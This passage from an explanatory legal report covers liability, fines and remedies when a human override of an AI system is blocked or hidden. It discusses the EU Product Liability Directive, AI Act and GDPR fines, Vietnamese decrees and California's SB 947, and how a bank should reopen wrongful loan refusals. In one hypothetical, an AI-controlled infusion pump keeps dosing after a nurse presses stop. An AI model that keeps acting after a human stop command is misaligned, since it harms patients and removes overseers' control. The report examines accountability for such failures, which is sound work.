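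A refused borrower should learn from that explanation which income figure the tool used. The explanation might not include who switched off the button, because that is a fact about the bank's staff and settings. The borrower may need a court order or a regulator's investigation to find out.

In US federal courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept, the court may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company only if it intended to deprive its opponent of them. A bank that carelessly lets a routine schedule delete records may therefore avoid that instruction, so a prompt written request to preserve records is useful.

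### The Product Liability Directive

Claimants in the EU will soon have better legal means of claiming for physical injuries. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The 1985 directive will continue to apply to older products.

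The new directive will rarely help a refused borrower. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the claimant did not use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as having to take a more expensive loan. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with rules on disclosure and presumptions for fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

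Suppose an AI system sets the dose on a patient's infusion pump, a nurse sees that the dose is too high and presses "Stop", and the pump keeps running. The injured patient sues the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive.

The patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the medical record and the nurse's statement. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, including the version history and the tests of the stop button, and to present it in an easily understandable form. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can ask for relevant evidence from the patient on similar terms.

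The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume that the pump was defective in any of these circumstances:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence as ordered
- the pump breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the damage results from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

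A pump that keeps running after someone presses its stop button seems to have an obvious malfunction. If the pump is defective and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

It is harder to prove that an override was hidden than that it was blocked. A medical pump's stop function might work but sit in a menu the nurse never found, and the manufacturer could argue that the nurse was badly trained. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the manufacturer has disclosed evidence, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the patient shows that whatever is presumed is likely.

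The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it might use its log to show that the pump stopped within a second and that the overdose had happened earlier. If its own later update removed the warning, it usually cannot escape liability by arguing that the pump was sound when it left the factory.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A claimant has to check whether the country concerned has done so, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite it. National laws may also differ on whether a manufacturer is liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time.

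### The highest fines a firm could face

Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system whose override button does nothing can be fined for breaching Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. Article 99, which sets the fines, does not mention Article 14, but it lists breaches of Article 16 among those punishable by up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a bank that breaches its duties as a deployer under Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

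For a firm with worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fines are:

| Law | Maximum | For this firm | When an authority can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, oversight duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | From 2 December 2027 for loan tools, with the exemption for older systems |
| AI Act, banned manipulation | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | Now |
| GDPR, Article 22 | €20 million or 4% | €80 million | Now |
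| Digital Fairness Act, Commission fines | 6% | €120 million | Only if it becomes law |
| SB 947, 300 violations | $500 each | $150,000 | From 1 July 2027 |

The Digital Fairness Act's 4 per cent figure works differently from the GDPR's. In coordinated cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities would have to be at least 4 per cent of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned. If the firm earns €500 million there, that means at least €20 million. Without turnover data, the maximum would have to be at least €2 million. The Commission's 6 per cent figure would apply only to widespread infringements with an EU dimension, so a hidden cancel button in one country would not expose the firm to a €120 million fine.

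Vietnam has a ban, but apparently no decree setting fines for breaches of its AI law had appeared by early December 2026. The law leaves the details of administrative sanctions to the government, and the law firm Baker McKenzie explained when it was still a draft that fines would need a sanctioning decree to be enforceable. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) describes Decree 142 as covering matters such as risk classification, labelling and serious incidents.

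Decree 401, which takes effect on 22 December, is a different decree, though the two are easy to confuse. Its fines go up to VND 200 million (about US$7,600), according to Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026). That maximum is for organisations, and individuals face half as much, according to *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. The decree punishes violations in the digital technology industry, including deliberate and unlawful obstruction of people who develop software or provide digital services.

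A lawyer might argue that this covers a disabled override button. The argument is weak because the decree protects the industry's lawful work rather than human control of AI. The AI law also repealed the AI chapter of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which suggests that legislators wanted to treat the two subjects separately.

Earlier drafts of the AI law would have set higher fines for breaking the ban. Dinh (2025), in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*, reported proposed fines of up to 2 per cent of global revenue for repeat violations involving prohibited systems, or up to €40 million for the firm in the table. The final law contains no such figure.

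Vietnam generally caps administrative fines on organisations at VND 2 billion, or about US$76,000. A bill would raise the cap to VND 3 billion, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Phạt hành chính có thể tăng lên 1,5 tỉ đồng* (2026). The government presented the bill to the National Assembly on 26 October, according to VietNamNet's *Trình Quốc hội đề xuất phạt hành chính tối đa 1,5 tỷ* (2026). Unless the AI decree gets a special limit, compensation and suspension may worry a large bank more than the fine. The AI law also allows criminal liability in serious cases, but a prosecutor would need an offence that fits the conduct.

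SB 947's fines are small enough that some employers might choose to risk them. Suppose a proper review takes an hour and costs $50. An employer that skips 300 reviews saves $15,000 and risks $150,000 in fines, at $500 per violation. Financially, skipping them is worthwhile if the chance of a penalty is below 10 per cent. The total could be higher if prosecutors count a missing review and a missing notice as separate violations. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, told the Guardian that California's new workplace AI laws "have teeth", but that is true of a $500 fine only if the state enforces the law often.

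### Why maximum fines predict so little

Under the AI Act, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, and whether the firm acted deliberately or tried to limit the harm. They must also consider fines other authorities have imposed for the same conduct. Adding the AI Act's €60 million to the GDPR's €80 million would therefore overstate what the firm is likely to pay for one disabled button.

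Under the European Data Protection Board's 2023 guidelines on GDPR fines, an authority starts with up to 10 per cent of the maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10 to 20 per cent for a medium one, and 20 to 100 per cent for a serious one. For the firm in the table, this means up to €8 million, €8–16 million, or €16–80 million. The authority then adjusts the amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances. A bank that disabled the button for a weekend and reopened the refusals would belong at the bottom of this scale.

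Even very large fines can be well below the maximum. Uber's revenue was about $44 billion in 2024, so the 4 per cent maximum would be nearly $1.8 billion, roughly twice its Dutch fine of €825 million. California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500 and Todd Snyder about $345,000 for the faulty opt-outs described earlier, amounts that a large company could easily pay.

Payments to victims can exceed the penalty. Amazon's Prime settlement consisted of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to airlines and the families of those who died.

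The bank's case also has almost no precedent, since no published decision appears to punish a company specifically for blocking a human override. The Uber cases were about absent or unproven human review, the Tesla cases about drivers' attention and misleading names, and Amazon's about cancellation. The Dutch order against Meta comes closest, but Meta's users were choosing their own feed rather than correcting a decision about someone else.

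A lawyer can cite these cases for some points, such as the need for evidence of real review. They are little help in estimating the fine a regulator would impose for an override button shown in grey.

### Repairing the system and its decisions

In addition to any fine, a vendor that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it once the relevant duties apply. If the system presents a risk, the authority can order the same steps and set a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

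An order should state that an ordinary loan officer must be able to overturn a refusal and approve the loan within the time allowed for the application, and should require a test with seeded errors afterwards. An order to "restore human oversight" would be too vague, because the vendor could comply by putting the override button in a menu.

Suspension makes sense if the repair will take weeks and the tool keeps sending wrong refusals. For software on the vendor's servers, a recall may mean restoring an older version or cutting off access. Suspension or recall can hurt applicants who need money quickly, so the bank needs enough staff to decide files by hand. It could keep using the tool for approvals and suspend only its refusals.

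In Vietnam, the authorities can suspend a system whose provider classified it dishonestly. They can also request the suspension, recall or re-evaluation of a system after a serious incident. One wrong refusal probably does not qualify as a serious incident, but thousands might, because the definition includes significant damage to property or human rights.

The bank must then deal with the refusals it has already sent. A data protection authority can order it to bring its processing into line with the GDPR and to respect applicants' rights. It is less certain whether the authority can make the bank reconsider every past refusal, especially for people who never asked for a review. The bank should offer them a review anyway, because applicants who didn't know the officer was powerless had no reason to ask.

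Reopening the cases may cost less than the bank fears. If the bank sent 3,000 refusals a month and the button was off for three months, it has 9,000 files to check. At 15 minutes a file and €40 an hour, that costs €90,000. The bank can start with self-employed applicants and cases with low-confidence scores, where mistakes are most likely.

Officers should decide each file from the documents as they stood at the time and then ask whether the applicant still wants the loan. Someone who needed a car in October may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate by January, in which case the bank may owe compensation for the extra interest. The bank should also delete the wrong refusal from its records and tell any credit agency that received it, so that the next lender does not refuse the applicant because of the error.
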